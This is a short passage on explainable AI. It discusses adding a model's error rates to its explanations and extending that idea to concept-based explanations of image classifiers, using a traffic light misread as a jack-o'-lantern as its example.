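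Chen and colleagues suggest helping readers recognise mistakes by adding information about the model's errors to the explanation, such as how often the model is right when "Chicago" is an important word. The same could work for concepts. A reader shown the traffic light that a network took for a jack-o'-lantern would benefit from knowing how often the network is wrong when "dark background" contributes most to the output. Calculating that figure requires photographs with correct labels, which the model and its concepts cannot provide.
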